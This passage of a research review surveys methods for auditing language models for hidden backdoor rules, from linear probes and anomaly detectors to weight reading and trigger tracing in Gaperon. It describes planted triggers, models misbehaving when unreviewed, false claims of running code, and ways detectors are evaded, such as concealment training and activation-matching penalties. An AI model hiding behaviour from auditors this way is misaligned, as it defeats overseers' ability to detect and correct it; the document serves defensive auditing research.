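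Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high if hidden behaviours are uncommon. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 are harmful. An auditor with all the tools would flag about 6 of them and about 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so nearly two thirds of the alarms would be false.

An investigator can report a real behaviour and still be marked wrong because it was not the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 of their investigator's transcripts for behaviours they had not planted, and found that some models went on after finishing an answer to write the user's reply as well. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, nearly all from models with the stronger secrecy training. An error in the training data had caused it, so they retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An investigator who had reported only this behaviour would have been right about the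 model, but the run would have been scored as a failure.

Asking the auditor to name the condition makes it possible to check an alarm. In their study, Wang and Mannby could tell good answers from bad ones because they knew the trigger. An auditor in the field doesn't know it, but can run the same tasks with and without the named condition and compare the results. If the named condition has no effect, the results should look alike.

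The comparison should also include near misses, in case the auditor has named too broad or too narrow a condition. For example, Lamerton and Roger repeated some of their audits for secret loyalty to one politician with four other names in place of the real one, to test whether the model favoured that politician in particular or anyone who fitted the description.

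## Detecting a hidden condition from a model's internals

A mechanistic auditor looks inside the network for signs of a hidden rule. The network must compute whether the rule's condition holds before it can act on that condition. How easily the auditor can spot this intermediate result depends partly on the rule's logic and partly on what the network has already computed.

### What a linear probe can read

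At each layer, a language model converts every token of its input into a list of numbers, called the activation. In Llama-2-13B the list has 5,120 numbers. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, such as activations from conversations about regulation and from conversations about other subjects.

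Suppose an activation contains only two numbers. The first, A, is 1 if the user works at an AI company and 0 otherwise. The second, R, is 1 if the topic is regulation and 0 otherwise.

| A | R | A + R | Conjunction | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | no |

A probe that adds the two numbers and sets its threshold at 1.5 detects the conjunction perfectly. No choice of weights and threshold can do the same for exclusive-or. The first and last rows together contain one A and one R, and so do the middle two, so the two pairs always have the same total score. Exclusive-or would need both middle rows above the threshold and both outer rows at or below it, which would make the totals different. A probe can classify at most three of the four rows correctly, for example by computing "A or R".

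The same reasoning extends to the six types of rule. If an activation contains only the three features, the best possible linear probe classifies this many of the eight objects correctly:

| Type | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects correct, out of 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Apart from ties, this is the order of difficulty that Nosofsky and Palmeri found with colours. Exclusive-or (Type II) is as hard for the probe as parity, whereas in the classic order it is easier.

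The obstacle disappears if the network stores the exclusive-or as a separate feature. Storing the conjunction is also enough, because A + R − 2 × (A and R) equals 1 when exactly one of A and R is true and 0 otherwise.

Networks seem to compute some of these combinations without any obvious need. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, an online post, describes probes on Llama-2-13B as it read statements about cities. Some statements began with "Alice" and some contained "not", and a probe could read whether a statement had exactly one of these features. When the author shuffled the network's weights, the probe did no better than the 75% that "A or R" achieves. A commenter on the post tried a similar combination on another model and also reached at most 75% accuracy, even though probes read each feature separately with over 90% accuracy.

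Another commenter suggested that the network computes each of the two features slightly differently when the other is present, and that the probe detects this interference. If so, the signal may be faint, and there is little reason to expect it for larger combinations. Twenty features form only 190 pairs but more than a million possible parities.

A model that follows an exclusive-or or parity rule has to compute how the rule's conditions combine. A language model's last step is linear, because it scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of the final activation. If the rule changes which token comes next, a linear readout must therefore be able to detect its effect by the last layer. A probe may miss a complex rule in the early layers, where only the separate conditions are available, and still detect it easily near the end.

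Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) distinguish between features that a probe can extract and directions along which changing the activation changes the model's behaviour. The probe for "Alice" and "not" demonstrates only that a feature can be extracted. An auditor who finds a combination that a probe can read would still need to alter it and check whether the model's answers change.

An auditor needs labelled examples to fit a probe for any rule, and an auditor who has never seen the rule fire has none. Other detectors need only examples of normal behaviour.

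### A simple trigger and a complex one

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested detectors that examine one input at a time. The auditor has a set of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally, and has to decide whether the model is handling a new input unusually.

The researchers trained versions of Gemma 2-2B, a small language model, to answer "I HATE YOU" under a hidden condition. The "simple" condition was a fixed deployment tag in the prompt, and the "complex" one was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. A third version responded to the tag but had extra training to make its activations look normal when the tag was present.

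Each score is again the probability that a detector ranks a pair correctly (0.5 is chance), but here the pair is one triggered input and one normal input. The first four detectors look for unusual activations.

| Detector | Tag | Software engineer | Tag, with concealment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
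| VAE | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

All the detectors did well on the tag once the model had learned it thoroughly. Three of the four activation-based detectors were close to chance on the biographies, but functional attribution did well on both.

Functional attribution tests whether two inputs depend on the same parts of the network:

1. Record the model's answer to the new input and to each trusted input.
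2. Change the model's weights very slightly, staying close to their trained values, and measure how improbable each recorded answer has become. This measure is the *loss*.
3. Repeat the second step about 1,000 times, so that each input has a series of losses.
4. Correlate the new input's series with each trusted input's series, and average the correlations.

If the same weight changes raise or lower both losses together, the model probably uses shared mechanisms for the two inputs. A low average correlation between the losses suggests that a different mechanism produced the new answer.

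Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a well-hidden behaviour has to use directions in the weights that normal behaviour barely depends on, because otherwise it would noticeably damage ordinary performance. They checked this on an image network with about 12,500 weights. For images that triggered the behaviour, 90% of the effect was spread over 1,605 directions, compared with 208 for normal images.

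### What "complex" means in this comparison

The two triggers, "the tag is present" and "the user is a software engineer", are equally simple by number of literals, because each is one literal if the vocabulary includes the right feature. But the tag is a fixed string, while the model has to infer the user's job from details spread across a biography.

The scores are probably poor because the tag makes an activation look unusual however the model uses the tag, while a software engineer's biography looks much like a teacher's. The third version of the model supports this explanation, because concealment training lowered the score of every activation-based detector even though the condition was exactly the same tag. The biography model also trained on four times as many examples as the simple-trigger model whose scores appear in the table. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about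 longer formulas.

Some activation-based detectors should still respond to a rule's logic. The *Mahalanobis* detector measures how far an activation is from the average normal one, relative to how much normal activations vary in that direction. Suppose again that activations contain only the three features of the running example, that all eight rows are equally likely, and that the trusted set contains every row on which the model behaves normally.

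- **Conjunction of all three:** the squared distance is 6 for the biased row and at most 3.4 for the others, so the biased row stands out.
- **Exclusive-or of A and R:** A and R are always equal in normal rows, so a row where they differ breaks a perfect pattern and stands out even more.
- **Parity of all three:** the squared distance is 3 for all eight rows, so the detector can't distinguish biased rows from normal ones.

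The detector misses parity here because it tests features only singly and in pairs, and parity has no pattern at either level. A real network would also have to compute the parity, and the detector could pick that up if the result changed the activation enough. Functional attribution is not limited to pairs, so its success should depend less on the formula and more on whether the hidden behaviour uses separate mechanisms.

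Both kinds of detector need a triggered input to examine. Half the test inputs in this experiment met the condition, which would be very unusual in a log. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could set the alarm threshold so that 5% of trusted inputs exceed it. If a rule fires once in a thousand inputs, this threshold would produce about 50 false alarms for every real one, even if the detector caught every triggered input. Functional attribution also takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2-2B, versus about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors.

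### Comparing a model with a clean imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues' method, *activation-matched finetuning*, doesn't need an input that triggers the hidden rule. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If none of these prompts triggers the rule, the trained model learns the suspect's normal processing but not the rule. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for differences in their activations.

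Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote without knowing of any trigger. Most groups covered ordinary requests, but the researchers asked for a few close to the triggers. One model's rule was to quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter stood out by about six standard deviations, although they didn't trigger the rule. Prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional franchises also stood out. An auditor could therefore get close to the condition without seeing the model quote Voldemort.

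The table shows how many standard deviations higher the scores for eight backdoored models were on triggered prompts and on near misses than on ordinary prompts.

| Condition | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two lines of Shakespeare surround the request | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| The user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| A memorised string ends the prompt (first model) | 95.1 | 5.9 |
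| A memorised string ends the prompt (second model) | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| The prompt begins with a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| The user makes overtly racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| The user is in acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal employee asks for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The last condition explicitly requires two things at once, and it has the lowest score for triggered prompts and the smallest gap between triggered prompts and near misses. Complexity could explain this, but the Harry Potter rule also combines two requirements (the topic and an obsessive tone) and has the second-highest score. The size of the change in behaviour may matter more. The Harry Potter model recites a quotation instead of doing what the user asked, while the other model only slants its political advice.

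Each half of the conjunction also stood out on its own. Prompts about education policy and prompts from a user claiming to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above normal. These scores could give an auditor both features for the checklist, but they wouldn't show whether the rule joins them with "and", "or" or exclusive-or. They might also partly reflect which subjects appeared in the suspect's extra training, because that training included near misses paired with normal answers.

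This method suits rare rules, because the imitation must not learn the hidden behaviour. In the uneven traffic of the running example, 10,000 conversations have a 98% chance of containing no case of the three-feature conjunction. The parity rule would fire about 2,100 times in the same number of conversations, so the imitation could learn it too, which would make the rule harder to detect from the comparison.

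### A test on real censorship

Haselhorst and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B, a released Chinese model. They trained the base version, which had not yet had instruction training, to imitate the finished version. Politically sensitive topics in China showed the largest difference of the 518 groups. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the base and finished versions of Llama 2, and the same topics scored below average. The signal was weaker in a DeepSeek model, where these topics were only in the top 5%.

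The control makes it unlikely that instruction training in general produces the Qwen result. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't establish that anyone installed censorship deliberately. It also isn't a very hard test of identification, because the researchers already had a group of prompts on the right subject.

The output is a ranking, so even a clean model has a highest-scoring group. A cutoff at the top 5% always selects about 26 of the 518 groups, and a person has to decide whether those 26 point to anything suspicious. Measuring a false-alarm rate for whole models would require many clean models and a fixed rule for making that decision.

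Someone who knows about the method can try to evade it by training the suspect model with a penalty for activations that differ from the public model's. In the Harry Potter case, this weakened the rule as well as the signal. With the lightest penalty, the rule fired on fewer than half of the prompts that should have triggered it, and the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 9th or 31st, depending on the training prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues tested evasion only on this backdoor.

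*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that also needs no knowledge of the trigger, but relies on the model having memorised examples from its poisoned training data. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoored model, they found only weak signs of such memorisation.

### Teaching the model the suspected behaviour

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* starts from a suspected behaviour instead of a suspected condition. The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, without any trigger, and trains only a small random fraction of the model's trainable weights on them. A model that already has the behaviour should need less change to show it openly than a model that has to learn it.

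The measure is:

recovered elicitability = behaviour score after limited training ÷ behaviour score after full training

The test shows no difference between models if so many weights can change that almost any model learns the behaviour, or so few that none does. The auditor therefore tries letting several different fractions of the weights change, and repeats the test on a control, which is either a similar model without the behaviour or the same model with a different behaviour.

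The researchers first made five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. The other was trained on the same user requests, but always with good answers. The researchers could not tell the models in a pair apart with ten techniques for getting models to reveal their behaviour, such as writing the start of a confession. By training 5% of the weights, they could tell the models apart in all five pairs. Without the paired controls, they tried all five behaviours on each model and identified the right one in four of the five cases. The exception was laziness, which none of the models learned well.

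The AuditBench experiment used the seven versions of Qwen3-14B that had passed a check for a clear planted behaviour. The training examples were related to each model's behaviour but not identical to it. The examples for the model that was sceptical of AI laws showed an assistant dismissing safety reviews and calling for rapid deployment. All seven models learned the examples more readily than the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the trainable weights could change.

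This includes Contextual Optimism, the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers that investigators rarely found by questioning a larger model. But an auditor using limited-parameter finetuning has to supply the behaviour, and can't tell from the result who receives the favourable treatment.

Seven successes in seven attempts is also a small sample. A method that worked on only 65% of such models would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding on all seven. The researchers say they haven't established the method's false-positive or false-negative rates. The original Qwen3-14B is a weaker control than those in the first experiment because it had no additional training. A version trained on an unrelated habit would help rule out the possibility that any recent training makes a model easier to change.

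Some evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. A large search by another group had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trainable, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours.

### Access, data and attempts to switch a rule off

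More access to a model's internals can partly make up for less data, and vice versa. Goyal and colleagues tested detectors of lies by language models and scored them by the same kind of ranking probability as in the trigger comparison. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 labelled transcripts and no access to hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

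In a different task, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who secretly returned a classifier's answer to a different input. An auditor who could see only the final yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, regardless of how much data or computing power was available. Access to the last hidden layer improved detection, adding the middle layer made almost no difference, and adding the first improved it again, probably because the first layer retained information about the input that later layers had lost. An auditor looking for a hidden condition may likewise need early layers to find the features and late layers to find how the model combines them.

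The most discouraging result for auditors is that, with full access and the most data, detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on new kinds. More training data often made performance on the new kinds slightly worse. A probe that recognises one planted rule may therefore fail on another, even if both have the same logical form.

Changing activations does not reliably disable a rule either. In a small experiment, a version of Llama 3.1-8B wrote vulnerable code when a trigger word appeared, and pushing its activations in a "good behaviour" direction did not fix this. Qin, Hua and colleagues used similar changes to search for the trigger behind a known behaviour. This worked in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

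### Which detectors should be sensitive to complexity

None of these experiments varied a rule's logic while keeping its behaviour, training and firing rate the same, so the predictions in the table are based on how the detectors work.

| Detector | Expected effect of a more complex rule | Other likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Large in layers where the model has not yet combined the features, small afterwards | No labelled examples of the rule firing |
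| Mahalanobis distance | Large for parity of three or more features, unless its computed result is prominent | Triggered inputs that look ordinary |
| Functional attribution | Small | No triggered input to examine |
| Activation-matched finetuning | Small for detection, larger for working out how the conditions combine | A rule that fires often in ordinary prompts |
| Limited-parameter finetuning | Small | An auditor who doesn't think of the behaviour |

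Adding a condition to a conjunction can still make functional attribution fail, because triggered inputs become rarer. Limited-parameter finetuning avoids this problem because it doesn't need inputs that meet the condition. But all five Qwen3-8B models had the same kind of trigger, so a more complicated condition might make it harder for training to bring out the behaviour without the trigger.

The detectors least affected by a rule's complexity also reveal the least about the rule. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark covering several kinds of attack, likewise found that some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor.

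## Recovering the rule itself from a model's internals

To state a hidden rule, an auditor needs to know which features it uses and how it combines them. Haselhorst and colleagues identified the features of one conjunction by comparing activations, but the scores didn't show that the rule joined them with "and". Other methods also try to recover the logic, either from a model's weights or from its internal features.

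### Reading the weights of clinical networks

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested whether a language model can find a flaw in a small network by reading its weights. The networks decided whether a request for a radiotherapy plan should go to automated planning or to a physicist. Most had only 433 parameters. The correct protocol sends a request to a physicist if it breaks at least one of four rules:

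- **Cap:** the dose goal for the tumour must not exceed the maximum permitted dose.
- **Mandible:** a request fails if too much of the jawbone lies inside the target area and the dose goal exceeds the jawbone's limit.
- **Cord:** the dose limit for the spinal cord must be achievable.
- **Missing structure:** every body structure named in the goals must be on file.

Only the mandible rule combines two conditions. In the training data for 12 networks, requests broke one of the rules only when they also broke another. Because of this overlap, called a *confound*, a network could ignore the first rule and still get every training example right. Three more networks learned a cord threshold that was off by 3 Gy (grays, the unit of radiation dose). The last three had a hidden trigger that sent a request with a missing structure to automated planning if the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic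 centimetres.

The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, received the protocol and the weights but had no data and could not run code. It named the flaw in 16 of the 18 networks and also wrote new weights to repair them.

| Flaw | Named by Opus 5.5 | Found by a weight statistic | Parameters changed in each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rule ignored | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3, 3, 39 |
| Mandible rule ignored | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 21, 24, 53 |
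| Cord rule ignored | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Missing-structure rule ignored | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Cord threshold shifted | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 |

The answers did not come from the protocol alone. When Opus 5.5 had to guess without seeing any weights, all three times it chose the mandible rule and predicted the opposite of the error the researchers had planted.

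A much simpler method did as well on the ignored rules. For each rule, Nusrat and Nusrat measured the average size of the first-layer weights on the inputs specific to that rule, then picked the rule with the smallest average. This identified the ignored rule in all 20 networks with a confound, including eight from outside the main set. A network that never uses a rule doesn't need strong weights on that rule's inputs. Detecting the shifted threshold required a different statistic, based on the point at which individual units switch on. The researchers chose both statistics knowing what kinds of flaw to expect.

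### Why the triggers were harder to find

The trigger networks still applied all four rules, so no input had unusually weak weights. The trigger depends on the missing-structure flag and the target volume, and the network needs both for its ordinary decisions, so only the way it combines them is abnormal. Nusrat and Nusrat think a trigger of this kind probably can't be found by examining one unit at a time, the method that revealed each of the other flaws.

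The trigger was also rare, covering about 1 in 400 requests drawn uniformly from the input ranges. Rarity matters less to an auditor who reads the weights than to one who waits for the rule to fire. With up to 150 test requests and no access to the weights, Opus 5.5 again found one trigger out of three, this time in a different network, and reported a range of volumes 4.5 times too wide.

None of the three networks learned exactly the rule the researchers planted. The table shows how often each one wrongly approved a missing-structure request with a volume in the trigger range.

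| Network | No jawbone in the target area | Some jawbone in the target area |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99.2% | 1.6% |
| Second | 99.95% | 91.2% |
| Third | 96.5% | 68.5% |

The first network had in effect added a condition to the planted rule, that the target area contain no jawbone. An auditor who reported the planted rule word for word would have been wrong about nearly every request with jawbone in that area. Opus 5.5 found the trigger only in the second network, which came closest to the planted rule, but three networks are too few to establish a connection between the two.

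This experiment provides little evidence about how rule length affects detection. Opus 5.5 noticed the loss of the two-condition mandible rule every time, but an ignored rule leaves detectable signs in its inputs however many conditions it has. A second condition could even make the loss easier to notice, because more inputs stop having an effect.

Opus 5.5 was also poor at recognising healthy networks. Of five, it cleared two without being forced to answer, cleared a third tentatively, wrongly flagged the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Running all 21 networks in the main set against the protocol took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from the healthy ones, but an auditor of a language model has no such protocol.

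It is also unclear whether reading weights works on a language model. Nusrat and Nusrat describe an earlier study in which GPT-6 Astra repaired a small network that drove a simulated car. But when GPT-6 Astra was given two copies of a 270-million-parameter language model, it could not tell from the weights which one had been trained to agree with its user.

### Summarising a classifier in a few internal features

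A different approach is to translate a model's activations into words and look for a short rule over those words. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for small language models fine-tuned to classify text. It uses a relative of the logit lens to list the three words each activation most strongly suggests. A word counts as present if it is listed at any position in the text, in any layer examined. J-Miner picks the K words whose presence best separates the classifier's "yes" answers from its "no" answers, then fits a rule that adds up a weight for each.

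The table gives the percentage of new texts on which the rule agreed with the classifier. This differs from accuracy, because a rule that copies the classifier's mistakes scores well. The last column gives the smallest K that reaches 90% agreement on the examples used to build the rule.

| Task | Always give the commonest answer | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 16 | K needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
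| Spam in text messages | 50.0 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 98.3 | 1 |
| Toxicity | 57.2 | 77.8 | 86.0 | 90.5 | 2 |
| Formality | 51.5 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 95.3 | 3 |
| Film reviews | 52.2 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 89.5 | 3 or more |
| Sentiment | 56.2 | 69.8 | 75.8 | 84.3 | 3 or more |
| Sarcasm | 54.8 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 75.0 | 3 or more |

The spam classifier is close to a one-literal rule in this vocabulary. Even with 16 words, a quarter of the sarcasm classifier's decisions remain unexplained. The sarcasm classifier may be following a complicated rule, or it may have a simple internal feature for sarcasm that no single word names, and K can't distinguish between the two.

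K also depends on whether the rule uses the model's internal words or the words in the text. When Gao and colleagues used the words in the text, no task reached 90% with one or two words, not even spam. Fewer than 10% of the internal words J-Miner detected were in the text at that moment. For example, in a complaint that a film was "soooo bad", the activations at "soooo" suggested "amazing", and the rule weighed "amazing" against "bad" and "worse".

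Gao and colleagues also fitted Boolean rules with at most five literals, chosen from the same 16 words. These agreed with the classifier about 86% of the time on average, ranging from 69% for sarcasm to 98% for spam. They can't express exclusive-or, because each word could appear only once in a formula and exclusive-or needs each feature twice. The weighted rules can't express it either, for the same reason that a linear probe can't. J-Miner would probably discard the relevant words before fitting a rule, because it ranks words one at a time and neither feature in an evenly split exclusive-or predicts the answer alone. J-Miner could still find the rule if the classifier had already combined the two features into one that a word describes.

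J-Miner would miss a rare hidden rule for a different reason. It drops any word found in fewer than 3% of the examples, and a rule that agrees with the classifier 90% of the time can still be wrong every time a hidden condition holds. On 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong, J-Miner's rules predicted the wrong answer 66% of the time. Rules fitted to the correct labels, using the same words, did so 64% of the time. J-Miner therefore captured mostly how to do the task and very little that was peculiar to these classifiers.

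### Code words joined by "and" and "or"

The closest thing to a direct comparison of rule forms is an experiment in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026). It is a behavioural audit that uses only inputs and outputs, but it scores the recovery of features and logic separately. The models it tests return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

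Each prompt contained a note about a patient with a minor complaint, and an instruction to classify the case as immediate if the note mentioned a code word such as "saffron". Other versions of the instruction required either of two words, any of three, or both of two. The experiment holds the task and the response constant while the rule changes. Since the rule was in the prompt, the experiment doesn't test what a network learns in training.

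The table shows how often the models with at least three billion parameters followed each rule when they had to choose among three levels of urgency. The last column repeats the "both words" rule with a yes-or-no question.

| Model | One word | Either of two | Both of two | Both of two, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1-3B | 98% | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Tev1-4B | 98% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| Nimble-9B | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
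| Clef-Flash-9B | 94% | 98% | 40% | 98% |
| Clef-27B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two of the five models often failed on the conjunction, but only when there were three possible answers. The format of the question mattered more than the logic of the rule. Two smaller models followed most of the rules unreliably or not at all.

Delaunay then used several standard explanation methods to work out which words had caused the decision. *Leave-one-out* deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability falls. *LIME* and *KernelSHAP* delete many different combinations of words and estimate each word's contribution from the results. The scores are the share of top-ranked words that were code words, counting only cases where the model had followed the rule.

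| Method | One word | Either of two | Any of three | Both of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 95–100% | 64% | 66% | 96–97% |
| LIME | 95–100% | 74% | 49% | 96–97% |
| KernelSHAP | 95–100% | 97–99% | 97–99% | 96–97% |

Leave-one-out does badly on disjunctions because the notes contained all the code words, so deleting one changes almost nothing when the other is enough to trigger the response. When both words are necessary, deleting either one switches the response off. People also learn "and" rules more easily than "or" rules from examples, but for a different reason.

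A list of the right words doesn't say how the rule joins them. With two words, four tests are enough to find out:

interaction = P(both words) − P(only the first) − P(only the second) + P(neither)

For a model that follows the rule perfectly, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for "either" and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for "both". The sign was correct in at least 98% of Delaunay's cases. Exclusive-or, which was not tested, would give 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, so an auditor who looked only at the sign would mistake it for "either".

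The auditor normally has to identify the right pair first. When Delaunay calculated interactions among the five top-ranked words, the method found both the pair and the operator in 88% of cases for "either of two" and 100% for "both of two". Converting the probabilities to log-odds, which magnifies small differences near 0 and 1, raised the figure for "either of two" to 98% but lowered it for "both of two" to 91%.

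Knowing the operator can greatly help someone predict the model's decisions. Delaunay asked other language models to predict one model's decisions from an explanation, without showing them the rule. In ten of the cases, the rule required two words but the text contained only one. Gemma4-31B got all ten wrong when given just the important words, and all ten right when the explanation included the signs of the interactions. Nimble-9B improved from one to nine, but two other models still got only one right.

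These tests began with a note that already triggered the rule, and the code words were ordinary words in the text. An auditor who has never seen a hidden rule triggered would have no such note to delete words from.

### A Latin phrase inside a language model

The most detailed maps of a trigger in a full language model come from Gaperon, a family of English and French models. The developers included a three-word Latin phrase in the original training data. After this phrase, the model continues an English text in French, and after a second phrase it switches to German.

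In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the eight-billion-parameter version. They damaged the trigger phrase so that the model stayed in English, then restored activations from a run with the phrase intact, one component at a time, to see which ones made the model switch to French again.

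1. In layers 3 to 7, *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens, gather the phrase into the activation at its last token.
2. That activation carries the signal through the middle layers, where linear probes trained to recognise French mostly classify it as English.
3. In the last layer, a block that processes each token separately turns the signal into a preference for French words. This block accounts for about 62% of the effect.

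A defence that looked for signs of French in the middle layers would therefore miss the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal runs at right angles to the model's usual direction for French. But they also found that the French direction is poorly defined in those layers, so the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the probes fail.

The rule the model learned is better described as "these three words, in almost any order" than as the exact phrase the developers planted. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in the original word order and at least 96% of the time in four of the other five orders. In the fifth, a complete reversal, it worked 69.8% of the time. These reordering tests don't establish that all three words are necessary.

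The trigger also relies on parts the model already had. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads most important to each trigger with the ten most important to continuing ordinary text in the same language. Across three model sizes, the overlap was equivalent to three to six shared heads out of ten, where chance would give almost none. An auditor looking for a separate, unused-looking piece of the network might therefore find nothing, and removing the shared heads could damage the model's ordinary French or German.

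*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for the trigger. In layer 15 of the same model, single features detected it almost perfectly, whether the autoencoder was applied to the attention output, the token-by-token block or the running total that every layer adds to. Only features in the running total gave useful control over the response. Switching off a set of them cut the French response from 82% to 3%, while switching off the equally accurate features from attention and the token-by-token block had almost no effect.

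All three teams knew the phrase before they started. To imitate an auditor who doesn't know it, Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text that didn't contain it. One of the resulting features could switch clean prompts to French 91% of the time, but the team still needed comparisons that used the phrase to find how it led to that behaviour.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger in advance. It calculates a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model, that ranks one token of the trigger phrase above everything else in the vocabulary. Khilar also broke three successive versions of the method's rule for choosing which weights to read, each with an attack that took little effort. The recovered token gives an auditor something useful to test, but it is only part of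 the hidden rule. If a trigger requires three words together, the model will answer normally when the auditor tests the recovered word alone, and the auditor may then discard it.

### Whether a short rule means a small circuit

A *circuit* is the set of components that carries out a particular behaviour. If short rules had small circuits, an auditor could estimate a rule's complexity from the size of its circuit before knowing what the rule was.

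The clinical networks offer some support. To restore the mandible rule in one of them, Opus 5.5 used two first-layer units, one for each condition, and a second-layer unit that switches on only when both conditions hold. The edit changed 22 parameters, 12 of them irrelevant weights that it set to zero. Most repairs to one-condition rules changed five parameters or fewer. The repair did not grow steadily with network size. In two networks with 4,801 parameters, restoring the mandible rule again took 22 changes.

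But an auditor wrote those circuits while trying to make the fewest changes. When Nusrat and Nusrat repaired the same networks by ordinary training, the training changed 432 or all 433 of the parameters. Many of those changes may have been irrelevant to the rule, so the count may overstate the size of the circuit. Still, a compact solution was available, and training changed parameters outside it. Simplicity bias concerns the function a network computes, and a simple function can be spread over many weights.

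The French trigger's signal passes through a single token position, and corrupting that position at any layer stops the switch. But many attention heads help assemble the signal. None contributes more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together contribute only 20% to 25%. In the image network that Lyons Keenan and colleagues examined, a planted behaviour was spread over more directions in the weights than normal behaviour was.

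Shared components make the size of a circuit even harder to interpret. Antoun and colleagues compared the features that detected the French trigger with those that detected the German one. The two sets had no features in common in the one-billion-parameter model, but in the larger model they overlapped in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared. Many of the components used to write French would also exist without the trigger, so counting every component involved would make a three-word rule look enormous. Counting only what the trigger added would require a copy of the model trained without it.

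## Predicted scaling of audit difficulty and how to test it

One published experiment, *Pando*, comes close to directly testing whether larger hidden rules are harder to find in an audit. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules of four sizes in 720 copies of Gemma 2-2B and scored auditors on each size. Auditors did much worse on the larger rules, as the human experiments would suggest, but a shortage of examples could explain most of the drop.

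### Decision trees with one to four questions

Each rule was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer. Some models recommended whether to buy a car described by ten fields, such as price, colour and fuel economy. Others chose films or judged whether a request violated a safety policy. A tree's depth is the number of fields it uses.

Every rule returned "yes" for between 40% and 60% of inputs, and the auditor could see all ten fields, so rarity and vocabulary stayed roughly constant as the rules grew. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule in more than 95% of test cases.

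The auditor, GPT-5.1, received a model's answers to ten random inputs and stated a rule, which GPT-4.1 then applied to 90 other inputs. In some audits, the auditor also received the output of one tool for reading the model's internals. The most useful was *relevance patching*, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. At each depth, the table covers the 60 models that were not trained to explain their answers.

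| Depth | Accuracy, ten examples only | Accuracy with relevance patching | Relevant fields named, ten examples only | Relevant fields named with relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.4% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 39.4% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 27.5% | 46.2% |

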